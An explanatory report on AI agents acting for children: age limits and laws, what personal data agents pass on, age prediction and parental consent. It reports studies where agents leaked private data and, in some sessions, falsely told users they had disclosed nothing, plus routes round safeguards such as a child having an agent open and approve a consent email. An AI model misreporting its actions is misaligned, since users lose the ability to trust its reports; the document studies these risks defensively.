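If the seller offers collection only, the agent should not agree a time and place for the child, even if the child offers to bring a friend. The mother can arrange to collect the console herself, preferably somewhere public. She can test it before she pays, and the seller never learns where the child lives.

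## Should an agent open accounts or state an age for a child?

An agent should never open an account for a child on a service that doesn't admit children of that age. If the service does admit them, the agent can prepare the form, but a person should enter the birth date, accept the terms and pass any age check.

### The five parts of signing up

| Part | What it tells the service | What the agent may do | What a person should do |
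|---|---|---|---|
| Give a birth date | How old the user is | Explain why the service asks | Enter the date |
| Accept terms | That the user agrees, and often that the user is old enough | Find the age rule and summarise the rest | Tick the box |
| Prove age | That a face or document belongs to the user | Explain the options | Complete the check |
| Create a username and password | Very little | Suggest a username | Choose the password |
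| Grant permissions | What the service may see or do | Leave optional ones off | Turn on any that the user wants |

An agent can misstate a child's age even when nobody asks it to. If the child hasn't given a birth date, an agent trained to finish tasks might enter January 1, 1990 to get past a required field, or the browser might autofill the mother's saved birth date.

The terms can also contain a claim about age. If the box is labelled "I am 18 or over and accept the terms", ticking it for a 14-year-old is a lie, even if the form never asks for a birth date.

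An age check requires evidence about a particular person, such as a photo of their face. If an agent uploads a mother's driving licence for her child, it presents her proof of age as the child's. Even a 16-year-old who would pass should do the check personally, because a check that software can complete provides little evidence about the person using the software.

Choosing a username or password doesn't deceive the service about the child's age. The agent can suggest a username without the child's real name or birth year, and the child can choose a password outside the conversation so that it doesn't stay in the chat history. Granting permissions, such as access to location or contacts, doesn't deceive the service either, but it can reveal a lot about the child.

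### Which age limits an agent will meet

Many US services set a minimum age of 13 because of the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). The law requires a service that is aimed at children, or that knows a user is under 13, to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting the child's personal information. Many companies exclude younger children to avoid asking for that consent, so when a 12-year-old can't have an account, the reason is usually the company's own rule.

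The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets children consent to an online service's use of their data from age 16 by default, but countries can lower that age to as little as 13. Germany uses 16 and France 15. When a service relies on consent, a parent has to give or authorise it for a child below the country's age.

Australia has a stricter rule for social media. Since December 10, 2025, the platforms it covers have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from having accounts. Parents can't waive the limit, and platforms face penalties for breaking the rule, but children and parents don't.

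Marketplaces and payment services often require users to be 18, which is understandable when minors can cancel their contracts.

A parent's approval is therefore enough in some places but not in others. The parent of a 14-year-old in Paris may be able to authorise an account, but a 14-year-old in Sydney can't have an Instagram account even if both parents agree.

### How often children give a false age

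Many children already have accounts with a false age. In 2022, Ofcom published an online survey of about 1,000 UK social media users aged 8 to 17. Of those with their own profile, 32% had one that listed them as 18 or over. Up to two-thirds of the 8- to 12-year-olds with profiles had help from a parent or guardian setting one up.

These figures depend on what the children remembered and were willing to admit. The survey also predates the UK's stricter age checks, so the share may be lower now.

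Some children whom a platform lists as adults probably never claimed to be adults. A 10-year-old who claims to be 13 will be listed as 18 when they are 15.

The child can then lose protections that depend on age. From January 1, 2027, for example, a California law will protect children under 16 from social media features that it calls "psychologically exploitative". Meta, TikTok and Google have sued to stop the law (Smalley, 2026, *Social media giants sue California to overturn law shielding kids*). If it survives, a 14-year-old whose account says 18 could easily go without that protection.

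### Age laws for app stores and operating systems

Several US states want the app store or the device to supply a user's age, so that apps don't have to rely on the age each user types in. In 2025, Texas, Utah and Louisiana passed laws that require app stores to verify ages, link each minor's account to a parent's, and get the parent's consent before the minor downloads or buys an app. Alabama followed in February 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparing Enacted App Store Accountability Acts* (2026). California chose a less demanding system, in which whoever sets up a device states the age of its main user.

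| State | When it applies | How the age is established | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Now, while an appeal continues | The app store verifies it | The attorney general, and individuals through consumer protection law |
| California | January 1, 2027, or by July 1 for devices already in use | The account holder states it | The attorney general |
| Utah | May 6, 2027 | The app store verifies it, and a parent attests to a minor's age | A harmed minor or the minor's parent |
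| Louisiana | July 1, 2027 | The app store verifies it, and a parent may attest to a minor's age | The attorney general |

The Texas law has had the most trouble in court. It was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but federal judge Robert Pitman blocked it in December 2025. He held that it probably violated the First Amendment by restricting speech based on content, according to JURIST's *US federal court blocks Texas app store age verification law* (2025).

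In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026), the Fifth Circuit appeals court let Texas enforce the law during the appeal. Two of the three judges reasoned that downloading an app is a commercial transaction even when the app is free, because users provide their data in exchange. Courts review limits on commercial speech less strictly than limits on other speech, and these judges thought Texas would probably meet the less strict standard. The third judge agreed only with the result. On July 6 the Supreme Court declined to block the law, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026). None of these rulings finally decides whether the law is constitutional.

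A trade association withdrew its court challenge to Utah's law in April 2026, after legislators had removed the state's power to enforce the law, according to *Utah Amends App Store Accountability Act (ASAA)*. Louisiana replaced its 2025 law before it took effect. The new version, the Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 977* (2026), covers app stores on computers and game consoles as well as phones.

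California amended its law in September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces the final text. The digital rights group EFF considers the underlying law unconstitutional but acknowledges that it doesn't require age verification. If someone enters a false age when setting up a phone, the phone will pass that age on to the apps.

The Utah Legislature's *Utah App Store Accountability Act Amendments* (2026) bars app stores and developers from enforcing their terms against a minor without a parent's verified consent. Louisiana's law has the same rule, and Texas has a similar one for app stores. If an agent accepted an app's terms for a 14-year-old without involving a parent, the developer couldn't enforce the agreement. Both the developer and the parent would be better off if the agent asked the parent to accept the terms instead.

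### How a phone passes on an age

Apple and Google give apps a user's age range, known as an age signal. According to Apple's *Age Range for Apps & Privacy*, an iPhone app specifies the age ranges it needs, and the phone uses the birth date on the user's Apple Account to work out which one applies. An app that sets limits at 13, 16 and 18 might receive the range 13 to 15 for a 14-year-old, so it doesn't need the child's birthday.

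An Apple setting makes the phone ask before sharing the user's age range. But for accounts created in Texas since June 4, 2026, Apple says it always shares the range with developers. It also requires under-18s there to belong to a Family Sharing group and to ask permission for every app download. The system may still have gaps. In *Age assurance in Texas*, a post on Apple's developer site, a developer complained that some Texas users could decline to share their range during testing.

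Google's *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)* lists default age ranges of 0–12, 13–15, 16–17 and 18 or over. An app first asks for access to the user's age signal. According to Google's *Request age signals*, the response shows whether the user has shared it, hasn't shared it, or still needs to verify their age. Android Authority's *Google Play's got a new system for letting apps deliver age-appropriate experiences* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Google was preparing to offer the system worldwide.

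These signals go to apps, but a browser agent works on websites. An earlier draft of California's bill would have sent the signal to browsers and websites too, according to the digests CalMatters published, but legislators dropped that part. A marketplace's app on the child's phone might therefore receive a signal that the user is 13 to 15, while the marketplace's website, opened in an agent's remote browser, would receive none.

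The AI company can't fix this by forwarding the age signal to the marketplace. California forbids developers to share the signal with third parties for purposes that the law doesn't require, and Utah will forbid them to share it with anyone. But Utah will let a developer use the signal to enforce its own age restrictions and safety features. An AI company that receives a signal that the user is 13 to 15 could use it to stop its agent from claiming that the user is 18.

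### The limits

When an agent acts for a child, it should follow three rules without exception:

- It never states a false age.
- It never completes an age check for someone else.
- It never accepts terms that exclude the user.

A parent's approval doesn't change any of these. A parent can accept some risks for the child, but the agent would still be deceiving the service, and the parent can't consent to that on the service's behalf.

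The law supports these rules unevenly. Australia penalises platforms, and many American age limits exist only in a company's terms, so a child who asks an agent to enter a false birth date may not be breaking any law. The argument from honesty applies everywhere, because the service will act on the answer and the agent has reason to know that the answer is false. OpenAI's guidance to developers, which lets a user's first message authorise "passing age verification", needs an exception for children.

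Stating a false age can hurt the child as well as the service, because in some US states the child then loses the right to cancel a contract.

Some people enter a false birthday, such as January 1 of the right year, only to protect their privacy. An agent shouldn't do this either, but it can leave the field blank if the date is optional, or choose an age range if the form offers one.

For a service that may admit the child, the agent should work in this order:

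1. It finds the service's minimum age and any rule about parents.
2. If the service doesn't admit the child, it stops and suggests one that does.
3. If the child may join alone, it prepares the form and hands it to the child.
4. If a parent has to agree or hold the account, it hands the form to the parent. It does the same if it can't find a clear rule.

In both hand-offs, the agent leaves the birth date and the terms to the person. Chrome's agent may already hand account creation to its adult users, so this kind of hand-off would not be new.

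If the agent sees the child enter a false birth date after the hand-off, or the child mentions doing so, the agent should stop using the account for tasks. It should also stop using an older account for tasks if the service wouldn't have given it to the child at their real age. The agent can still help the child save their photos, correct the age or close the account.

The agent also shouldn't help a child get around an age check in other ways, such as looking for services with weak checks, explaining how others have passed, or continuing to try after a check has failed. It can explain what the check is for and how to appeal a wrong result, such as when a face scan puts a 17-year-old in the wrong age group.

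California's law bars the companies it covers from prompting users to change their age information, with no exception for corrections. If a sign-up fails and the agent suggests changing the age in the phone's settings, its company could be in breach. It is safer for the agent to explain how to correct an age only when the user asks.

### If children do this by hand anyway

A child can type a false birth year in a few seconds, so an agent that refuses to do it may prevent very few accounts with false ages. The refusal may only annoy the child, who then opens the account without the agent's advice on privacy settings. Parents often help children open these accounts, so it may annoy them too.

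This is a good reason not to expect much from the limit, but it doesn't justify dropping it. If the agent enters a false birth date, the company that runs it is telling another company that the user is an adult, even though it may have a signal on file indicating that the user is 13 to 15. A child who types the date lies to one service, but the company would be doing this for every child who asks, which would make stated ages less reliable even for services that try to use them well.

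An agent also saves a child the small effort of lying. A child might not bother to invent an adult identity for a shop they want to use once, but an agent could do it at ten shops while looking for the best price. The number of false accounts this would add is unknown.

Refusing does the child little harm if the agent still helps in other ways. It can say plainly that it won't enter a false age, then look for a service that accepts 14-year-olds or help the child ask a parent. Refusing does more harm when an age limit keeps a child from something important, such as a support service. In that case, the agent should help the child find one that accepts children their age.

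### The marketplace account

If the marketplace where the $180 console is listed requires users to be 18, the agent shouldn't open an account for the 14-year-old, even if the child says "just put 2004" as the birth year or the mother says she doesn't mind.

The agent also shouldn't open an account in the mother's name just because the child asks. The birth date would be true, but the mother wouldn't have accepted the marketplace's terms and might not know the account exists. The agent can send her the listing and prepare the form, then leave her to enter her birth date, read the terms and decide whether to accept them. If she does, the account is hers, and the child shouldn't use it to trade alone.

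If a different marketplace lets teenagers join with a parent's consent, the agent can prepare an account in the child's name and hand it to the mother for the steps a parent must complete. The child enters their real birth date.

Either way, the agent should first check whether anyone needs a new account. If the mother already has an account, she can use it to buy the console.

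## What information about a child may an agent pass on?

An agent should pass on only what the recipient needs for the task, and a private seller needs almost nothing about a child. Even if the mother in the console example has agreed to buy the console and let the agent write to the seller, the agent still has to decide what to put in each message and form. In tests, agents often include too much.

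### How an agent gives information away

A shopping agent has to disclose some information about its user. Amazon's "Buy For Me" feature, for example, sends a user's payment details and shipping address to other merchants, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. But an agent can easily disclose more than that during ordinary work.

An agent has the most opportunities to pass on a child's information when it fills in forms. A delivery form might require a name and address but also have optional boxes for a birth date and phone number. An agent that has this information might fill in all four.

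An agent can also reveal what it remembers from earlier conversations. If a child named their school while asking for homework help in September, the agent might mention it to a seller in December when explaining what time the child gets home. Attached files can reveal even more, since a school report that proves a child is a student may also show their birth date and grades.

The agent can also draw on accounts that the user is signed in to. Google says that auto browse, like Gemini Spark, may share the user's information with websites that it chooses itself. It may also use data from connected apps, such as Google Workspace. Google asks the user to check the plan, including the personal information in it, before the task starts, but the user can't yet see what information every form will require. If a child uses auto browse on a parent's computer, the connected email may contain information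 about the whole family.

Text on a web page can also mislead an agent into disclosing data.

Once an agent has passed a child's information to another company, the AI company's promises no longer protect it. Google's *Family Link Disclosure for Parents of Children under 13* states that Google's privacy notice doesn't apply to other companies' apps and websites.

### How often agents disclose too much

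*Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 300 tasks, such as booking appointments and ordering food, in ten imitation phone apps. The apps recorded everything an agent typed into a form, even if it never submitted the form. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 82.8% of the tasks, the highest rate of the five, but only 47.2% with an acceptable privacy score.

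All five models had the most trouble leaving optional personal fields empty. They averaged 41% on this in a mock government licensing app. The agents already had the data and didn't need to enter it, so Tang and colleagues suspect a general bias towards completing things.

*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) looked mainly at messages. Goel and Gurevych gave 15 agents 117 tasks, such as sending a colleague an update from a to-do list that also contained private appointments. On average, the agents disclosed something they should have withheld in 67.9% of the tasks, with rates from 13.7% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was also the best at including what the recipient needed. The researchers had searched for tasks likely to cause leaks, so the figures are useful for comparing agents but not for estimating how often they leak in everyday use.

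An agent can reveal a private fact through the options it clicks, even if it never types it. *AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that learned something private about a user on one website and then did a task on another. The second site always had an option that revealed nothing, and the user had told the agent not to share personal details. The agents still chose a revealing option in 61.1% of sessions, and in about a third of those they falsely told the user that they had disclosed nothing. A child's agent could similarly reveal which school the child attends by clicking a discount for its pupils.

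Telling an agent to be careful doesn't reliably prevent leaks. In a small test in *SPILLage* (Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), telling a shopping agent based on GPT-4o, an older model, not to use irrelevant information raised its disclosures from about 59 to 86 per 100 actions. A more specific instruction helped when Goel and Gurevych had three models list the recipient, and what that person should receive, before writing. Leaks fell from 51.7% to 16.2% of the tasks the models attempted, and the models also completed more tasks.

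Roh and colleagues had better results when they removed the irrelevant information before the agent started. One of their two agent systems then completed 99.4% of its tasks, up from 73.4%. An agent can't disclose what it doesn't have, so one shopping for a console shouldn't have access to a child's school files or old chats.

The users described in these four studies lead adult lives, with managers, divorces and union posts, so the results don't show whether an agent would be any more or less careful with a user it knew to be 14.

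### What US law requires for children under 13

The FTC writes the detailed rule under COPPA, the US privacy law for children under 13. According to the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), amendments to that rule took effect on June 23, 2025, and companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of them.

The rule covers commercial services that are aimed at children or know that a user is under 13. It protects personal information including a child's full name, home address, phone number and photograph, and any location precise enough to identify a street and town. A school's name isn't on the list, but it is protected if a service collects it from the child and combines it with a listed item, such as the child's name.

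To get verifiable parental consent, a company must make reasonable efforts to ensure that a parent learns how it will use the data and authorises that use. It must also choose a method that is likely to show that the person consenting really is the parent. The eCFR's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule)* lists several acceptable methods:

- a signed form
- a card payment that triggers a notification to the account holder
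- a phone or video call with trained staff
- an identity document, checked against a database or a photo of the parent's face
- questions that a 12-year-old in the household couldn't reasonably answer

A company can instead use an email or text message with an additional confirmation step, but only if it doesn't disclose the child's information to others. An agent that sends a child's address to shops discloses it, so the company would need one of the stronger methods.

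Since the amendments, companies have also needed a parent's separate consent to pass a child's data to third parties, unless doing so is "integral" to the service. The parent can refuse this consent and still let the company collect and use the data. The company must also tell the parent which third parties, or at least which kinds, will receive the data and why.

A parent who lets an 11-year-old chat with an AI assistant hasn't necessarily agreed to let it give the child's address to shops. The AI company could argue that delivery is integral to a shopping agent, which seems reasonable, but the argument is weaker for a general assistant that the child mostly uses for homework.

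### Who is responsible when an agent types?

Suppose an 11-year-old gives an agent their name and address, and the agent types both into an online shop's order form. The COPPA rule doesn't mention AI agents, but its definitions suggest how it would apply here.

The AI company is responsible if it knows the user is 11. It is collecting information from a child, so it needs a parent's consent. Sending that information to the shop counts as disclosure, which requires separate consent unless it is integral to the service.

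A shop aimed at children must also get a parent's consent itself. A general shop must do so only if it actually knows that the customer is under 13, and it might not learn this from a form that an agent filled in.

A shop could also argue that it collected the information from the AI company rather than the child. The FTC has said something similar about age checks. If a service learns a visitor's age from another source, such as a reliable third-party platform, it hasn't collected personal information from the child. But a name and address that a child dictates to an agent still come from the child, so I doubt this argument would succeed for an order form.

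Both companies can therefore be responsible for the same disclosure, but often only the AI company will know the child's age.

Before a company releases a child's information to other businesses, the COPPA Rule requires it to take reasonable steps to find out whether they can keep the information secure, and to get written assurances that they will. Read literally, this would stop an agent from giving an 11-year-old's address to any shop that has no agreement with the AI company. The company might argue that the requirement covers only businesses that handle data on its behalf, but the wording seems broader. Until a court or the FTC settles the question, it is safer for an agent to send an under-13's data only to businesses that have given these assurances.

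COPPA forbids a service from requiring a child to disclose more than is reasonably necessary to take part in an activity. This rule does little about optional fields, because an agent that fills one in has volunteered the information.

COPPA doesn't protect the child who wants the console, because that child is 14. Even if the child were 11, it probably wouldn't bind the seller, who is a private individual and doesn't run the marketplace. Any limit on what the seller learns therefore has to come from the sender.

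### What European and British rules add

Article 8 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets the ages at which European children can consent to a company's use of their data. For a younger child, the company must make reasonable efforts to verify a parent's consent, but only when it relies on consent. A shop that needs an address to deliver a book would normally rely on its contract with the customer instead, so Article 8 may not stop an agent from sending the address.

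The GDPR's rule on data minimisation is more useful here. It lets companies use only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, whatever the person's age. The rule is hard to apply to agents because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, it is hard to specify in advance what data an agent will use or for what purpose.

*Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes limiting an agent to the data needed for the task the user authorised. This would be stricter than the usual approach, in which a company can define its own purpose as broadly as "improving services". If the task is to buy a used console, the agent can't justify mentioning the child's school.

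The UK's Children's Code, a set of standards from the data protection regulator, protects everyone under 18. Under the code, online services that children are likely to use should collect as little data as they can and keep location tracking off by default. They shouldn't disclose a child's data without a compelling reason that takes account of the child's best interests. The code is a better starting point for an agent than COPPA because its default is not to share data and it also covers teenagers.

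### The limits

When an agent acts for a child, four limits should apply to everything it passes on:

1. It leaves optional personal fields empty.
2. It gives the least precise answer that works, such as a town instead of a full address when it asks about delivery costs.
3. It uses each piece of information only for the task and recipient it was meant for.
4. It applies the same limits to files, to choices that reveal something, and to information about the child's friends and family.

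The agent can then send each item if the task needs it, ask a guardian to approve sending it, or withhold it.

Software can help enforce limits on what an agent passes on. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes GAAP, a system that sits between an agent and outside services. It tracks where private data goes, asks the user about new disclosures, and blocks any the user hasn't permitted.

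A version of GAAP for children would have to send its questions to a parent instead of the child. It would also have to protect what the child types into the chat, because GAAP treats the user's prompt as public and a child may well put a home address there.

How an agent should treat a child's information also depends on who receives it. The table compares the console seller with a verified shop delivering a $12 paperback to the same child.

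| Information about the child | Console seller | Verified shop |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Withhold, and use the mother's name | Send |
| Age | Withhold, and pass any question to the mother | Send "under 18", but only if the shop needs to know |
| School | Withhold | Withhold |
| Home address | Approve | Send, if a parent has already approved it for deliveries |
| Phone number | Withhold | Approve |
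| Photograph | Withhold | Withhold |
| Live location | Withhold | Withhold |

The agent tells the seller nothing about the child without asking the mother, because she is the buyer and he can complete the sale without knowing that the child exists. He needs the family's address only if he posts the console, so the agent should wait until she has chosen delivery and then ask her before sharing it.

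The child's phone number would let the seller contact the child without going through the mother or the agent. If the seller needs a number, the mother can approve sending hers. A stranger who knows the name of the child's school can work out where the child will be at half past three on a weekday.

Live location is even more dangerous to pass on, and apps may also share it. By default, a child with a parent-supervised Google account can let apps use the device's location, microphone or contacts. Parents can change this in Family Link, but an agent shouldn't grant an app or website such access on the child's behalf.

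A parent who wants the seller to have something on the withheld list can send it personally.

### Health records

OpenAI's Health feature lets eligible US teens connect ChatGPT to Apple Health and to medical records from supported providers. The feature is on by default, but a linked parent can turn it off. A teen has to sign in to the provider and grant permission before ChatGPT can use the records. Some providers don't give teens access, and others require a parent's permission first.

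Suppose a 16-year-old with asthma asks an agent to fill in the medical form for a sports camp. Leaving out the asthma could be dangerous, but an agent that can read their whole medical record might also mention counselling that the camp has no reason to know about. In the *PersistBench* (2026) tests, health information was the kind that models most often carried from stored memories into settings where it didn't belong.

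Many US states let minors consent to certain kinds of care on their own. If an agent asks a parent to approve a disclosure about that care, the request could reveal it to the parent.

The agent should therefore answer only the questions on the form and give the form to the teen, who can correct the answers and take it to a parent if the camp wants a signature. The agent shouldn't send health information to anyone itself, except perhaps to the teen's own clinic, which already has the record. It also shouldn't have access to the records during other tasks, such as shopping.

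## How can an agent tell that its user is a child and that a parent has agreed?

An agent can't be certain of either. The company that runs it can combine several signs of age and ask a parent for consent through a channel the child doesn't control. All the limits on purchases, messages, accounts and personal information depend on these checks, because an agent that mistakes a 14-year-old for an adult won't apply them.

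### Five signs of age

| Source | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Stated birthday | What somebody typed at sign-up | A child can type any year |
| Age prediction | How somebody usually uses the account | It misses some minors and flags some adults |
| Face or document check | The age of the person who did the check | Somebody else may use the account later |
| Signal from the device | The age on file for the device's main user | It repeats a false birthday, and a shared phone gives its owner's age |
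| Remark in the conversation | What the person typing says about themselves | It may be a joke, or about somebody else |

Users gain much more by pretending to be adults than by pretending to be children. An agent should therefore believe a user who plainly says "I'm 14", even on an account with an adult's birthday. It shouldn't lift any limits just because a user types "I'm 18".

### How OpenAI predicts age

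OpenAI predicts the age of users with personal ChatGPT accounts, including those who gave a date of birth. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system may use the general topics a user talks about, the times of day they are active, how they use the account and how long it has existed. The prediction can change, so OpenAI may later switch an account it has treated as an adult's to a teen account. The user can keep using it and gets an email and a prompt to verify their age.

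When OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it defaults to the "safer experience", according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026).

An adult wrongly placed in ChatGPT's teen mode can appeal through Persona, which asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes these within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults still saw the check as an invasion of privacy.

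Age verification isn't available to every account, and OpenAI has warned that a fault in its mobile apps shows the "Verify age" option to people who can't use it. In January 2026, OpenAI promised to bring age prediction to the European Union within weeks, but that promise was still on its help page in August, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT for Teens is live*. OpenAI has since removed the notice, which suggests that the system now runs there.

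### How often these methods fail

In March 2026, The Decoder summarised a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system had classed minors as adults in about 12% of cases. It put the number of under-18s using ChatGPT at about 100 million a week. If the rate applied to all of them, the system would class about 12 million minors as adults, though OpenAI may have improved it since.

A later test was more discouraging. Testers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, an arm of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, registered several accounts as belonging to 19-year-olds and then wrote like young teenagers (*ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, 2026). Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that they sent about 1,000 prompts over a week, on subjects such as puberty and middle-school homework. They also told ChatGPT repeatedly that they were 13. It answered,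 "At 13, people can also be at wildly different stages of growing", but the accounts stayed in adult mode.

A few accounts can't establish an error rate, and a system that relies on an account's history may need more than a week to identify a child. But an agent can spend money within minutes. The user's age was in the ChatGPT conversation, but OpenAI's account system didn't act on it. When a user tells an agent that they are a child, the system should immediately limit which tools the model can use.

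Face checks can do better. The US standards institute NIST tests age estimation software on photographs and counts a false positive when the software puts someone who is too young at or above the age threshold. In its "Challenge 25" test, the threshold is 25, which leaves a margin for error around 18. The lowest false positive rate in May 2026 was 1.7%, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Because of that margin, many people aged 18 to 24 have to prove their age some other way.

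Younger children often talk to AI instead of typing, so a company might try to estimate age from speech. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) played recordings of children aged 5 to 11 to three general-purpose models, all now fairly old. The models judged the child to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of answers, depending on the model and the recordings.

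Two of their other findings apply to any age check:

- **Retries.** Gemini 2.5 Flash was wrong only 6.1% of the time on recordings with added noise. But the researchers put the question to it 27 times for each child, and 67.9% of the children passed at least once. A provider has to limit how often a user can try again.
- **Missing answers.** On short clips, an OpenAI model often refused to answer. Its error rate was 14.7% if a refusal counted as "child" and 80.1% if it counted as "adult". An agent should treat a failed check as no evidence of adulthood.

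### Why so many flagged users are adults

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to minors, and that an age prediction system catches 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. These figures are assumptions, though the share of minors would also be about one in ten if 100 million of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users were minors.

| | Flagged as a minor | Not flagged | Total |
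|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Adults | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The system misses 10 minors and flags 45 adults, so a third of the 135 flagged accounts belong to adults. Adults outnumber minors nine to one, so even a small error rate among adults produces many mistakes.

On a service with fewer children, more of the same system's flags are wrong. If only 20 of the 1,000 accounts belong to minors, it flags 18 of them along with 49 adults, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged accounts belong to adults. A flag is therefore weak evidence that the user is a child, though it is a good reason to ask for proof of age.

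The provider can tune the system to miss fewer minors, but it will then wrongly flag more adults. Whether the provider should do this depends on how much harm each kind of mistake causes.

### A miss costs more when the agent can pay

Vaishnavi J (2025), in *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, asks how accurate a system for identifying minors must be, given that it may mistake a 13-year-old for an adult. The answer depends on what the product can do.

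A chatbot that fails to recognize that its user is a child may show them unsuitable material, which can do serious harm. An agent that makes the same mistake can also make a payment that may be impossible to recover, or send a message that a stranger reads before anyone notices the mistake. A chatbot may also adjust its answers in response to a child's remarks, as ChatGPT did with the testers, but an agent has to either make a payment or not.

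Let *p* be the chance that the user is a child, *M* the cost of missing a child, and *F* the cost of checking an adult unnecessarily. Skipping the check costs *pM* on average, and checking costs (1 − *p*)*F*. The provider should check when *pM* is larger, which means when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

Suppose an unnecessary check costs an adult $2 in time and annoyance, and missing a child in an ordinary chat costs $18. The provider should then check users who have more than a 10% chance of being a child. If the agent can also make a console purchase that loses the child $180, the cost of missing a child, *M*, rises to $198 and the threshold falls to 1%.

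In the 1,000-account example, 10 of the 865 users the system didn't flag are minors, or about 1.2%. That rate is low enough to allow chatting but slightly too high to allow the $180 payment. The dollar amounts are invented, and nobody can put an exact figure on the harm of giving a stranger a child's address. But the calculation shows why a single flag shouldn't decide every kind of request.

A provider could rely on age prediction when people only chat, and ask for a face or document check before the agent first does something risky. Most of the 45 wrongly flagged adults would then have to prove their age only if they wanted the agent to buy something or write to a stranger.

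### A child on a parent's account

Even if every account-level method works perfectly, they can all miss a child who uses a parent's account. Once the 14-year-old's mother has verified her age with Persona, OpenAI stops running age prediction on her account, so it would still treat the account as an adult's even after the child had used it for months of homework.

The only evidence left is in the task itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions*, built a system that looks for signs of a minor in conversations. They tested it on dialogues in Chinese, most or all of them synthetic, so its scores may not carry over to real families. But its rules for weighing clues make sense for an agent too:

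- A clue counts only if it is about the person typing. "My son is 14" suggests an adult.
- Memories of school and quoted text don't count.
- One school word or an emotional tone isn't enough. Several weak clues count only if they agree and nothing stronger contradicts them.
- Too little evidence of a minor isn't proof of an adult.

The researchers also limited when the system may look for clues about a user's age, because guessing every user's age would be needless profiling. An agent could wait to look for these clues until it is about to do something it wouldn't do for a child.

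The agent's next step should depend on how strong the clues are. If the user asks for a console and mentions an exam, the agent should carry on, because the user may be a teacher or a university student. If the user writes "use mum's card, she's at work and I've got school tomorrow", the agent should stop before paying and ask the account holder to confirm on her own phone, with her fingerprint or face. This takes an adult a few seconds, and the agent doesn't have to accuse anyone of being a child.

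If a user says outright that they are 14, the agent should apply the limits for children for the rest of the session. It shouldn't lift them if the user then claims to be a 40-year-old who was joking, but it can if the account holder confirms the claim. The limits should end with the session. Otherwise, a parent whose child borrows their laptop would have to prove their age again each time.

The agent will still fail to recognize a child who types only "buy this one", so on a shared computer it is safer for the account holder to confirm every payment on her phone, whoever seems to be typing.

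### Why "my mum said yes" isn't evidence

A statement is evidence if people are more likely to make it when it is true than when it is false. A child who wants a console will type "my mum said yes" whether or not she did. If the agent accepts this as proof of permission, children will soon learn to type it.

A child may truthfully say that a parent agreed, even though the parent didn't agree to this particular purchase. A mother may have said yes to a console without knowing that it costs $180 or that the seller is a stranger. A screenshot of her text message may not show that she knew these details either, and a child can fake one.

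A parent's approval has to come through a channel that neither the child nor the agent can operate. If the provider emails the request to the mother and the agent is signed in to her inbox, the child can tell the agent to open the email and press "Approve". The request should instead go to an app on her phone that she has to unlock, and the provider should block its agent from opening approval pages.

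### What an approval has to contain

The parent needs to see four things, here filled in for the console:

| Part | Example | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Pay once for a used console | The agent also opening an account or arranging a meeting |
| Recipient | The seller's account and the listing | A payment to someone else |
| Sum | $180 in total, from the card ending in 4421 | Extra fees or a different card |
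| Expiry | 9 p.m. today, or as soon as the agent has paid | The agent reusing the approval next week |

For a message, the details should include the exact text instead of a sum. The provider should take these details from the payment or message the agent is about to send, not from the agent's summary, which could leave something out.

The payment system should then compare the approval with the actual payment and block the payment if they differ. If the seller raises the price to $195, the agent has to ask the parent again. If the model alone checks the approval, a child might talk it into accepting the higher price as close enough.

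The expiry time should follow the provider's clock. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that a teen could bypass the quiet hours a parent had set in ChatGPT by changing their device's time zone.

### What a linked account proves

A linked account is weak evidence of parenthood. OpenAI doesn't describe any step where the "parent" proves the relationship, so a teen could invite a friend or use a second email address of their own. A teen can link to only one parent at a time, so linking to a fake parent also prevents the real one from linking.

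The Youth AI Safety Institute sums up the problem as "Parental control is not parental consent". OpenAI requires under-18s to have a parent's permission to use ChatGPT, but it doesn't verify that permission at sign-up.

How much proof an agent needs depends on the action. A cardholder can approve a payment from their own card whether or not they are the child's parent, so to buy the console, the provider only has to establish that the card belongs to the person approving the payment. But the relationship matters before the agent writes to a stranger or gives out a home address. Someone grooming a child could persuade the child to link to him as a parent, and then approve messages to himself.

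An age check on the parent's account would exclude friends of the child's age, but not this man or an older brother. Even the methods that US privacy law accepts for parental consent to data collection mostly show only that an adult has answered. A provider could also require a payment card in the parent's name and accounts that have been linked for several weeks. None of these checks proves parenthood, but they would make it harder to set up a fake parent account quickly.

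A teen can unlink from a parent at any time. If unlinking also removed the approval requirements, a teen could unlink, buy the console and link again. An agent should therefore refuse every step that needs a guardian's approval until a parent is linked again.

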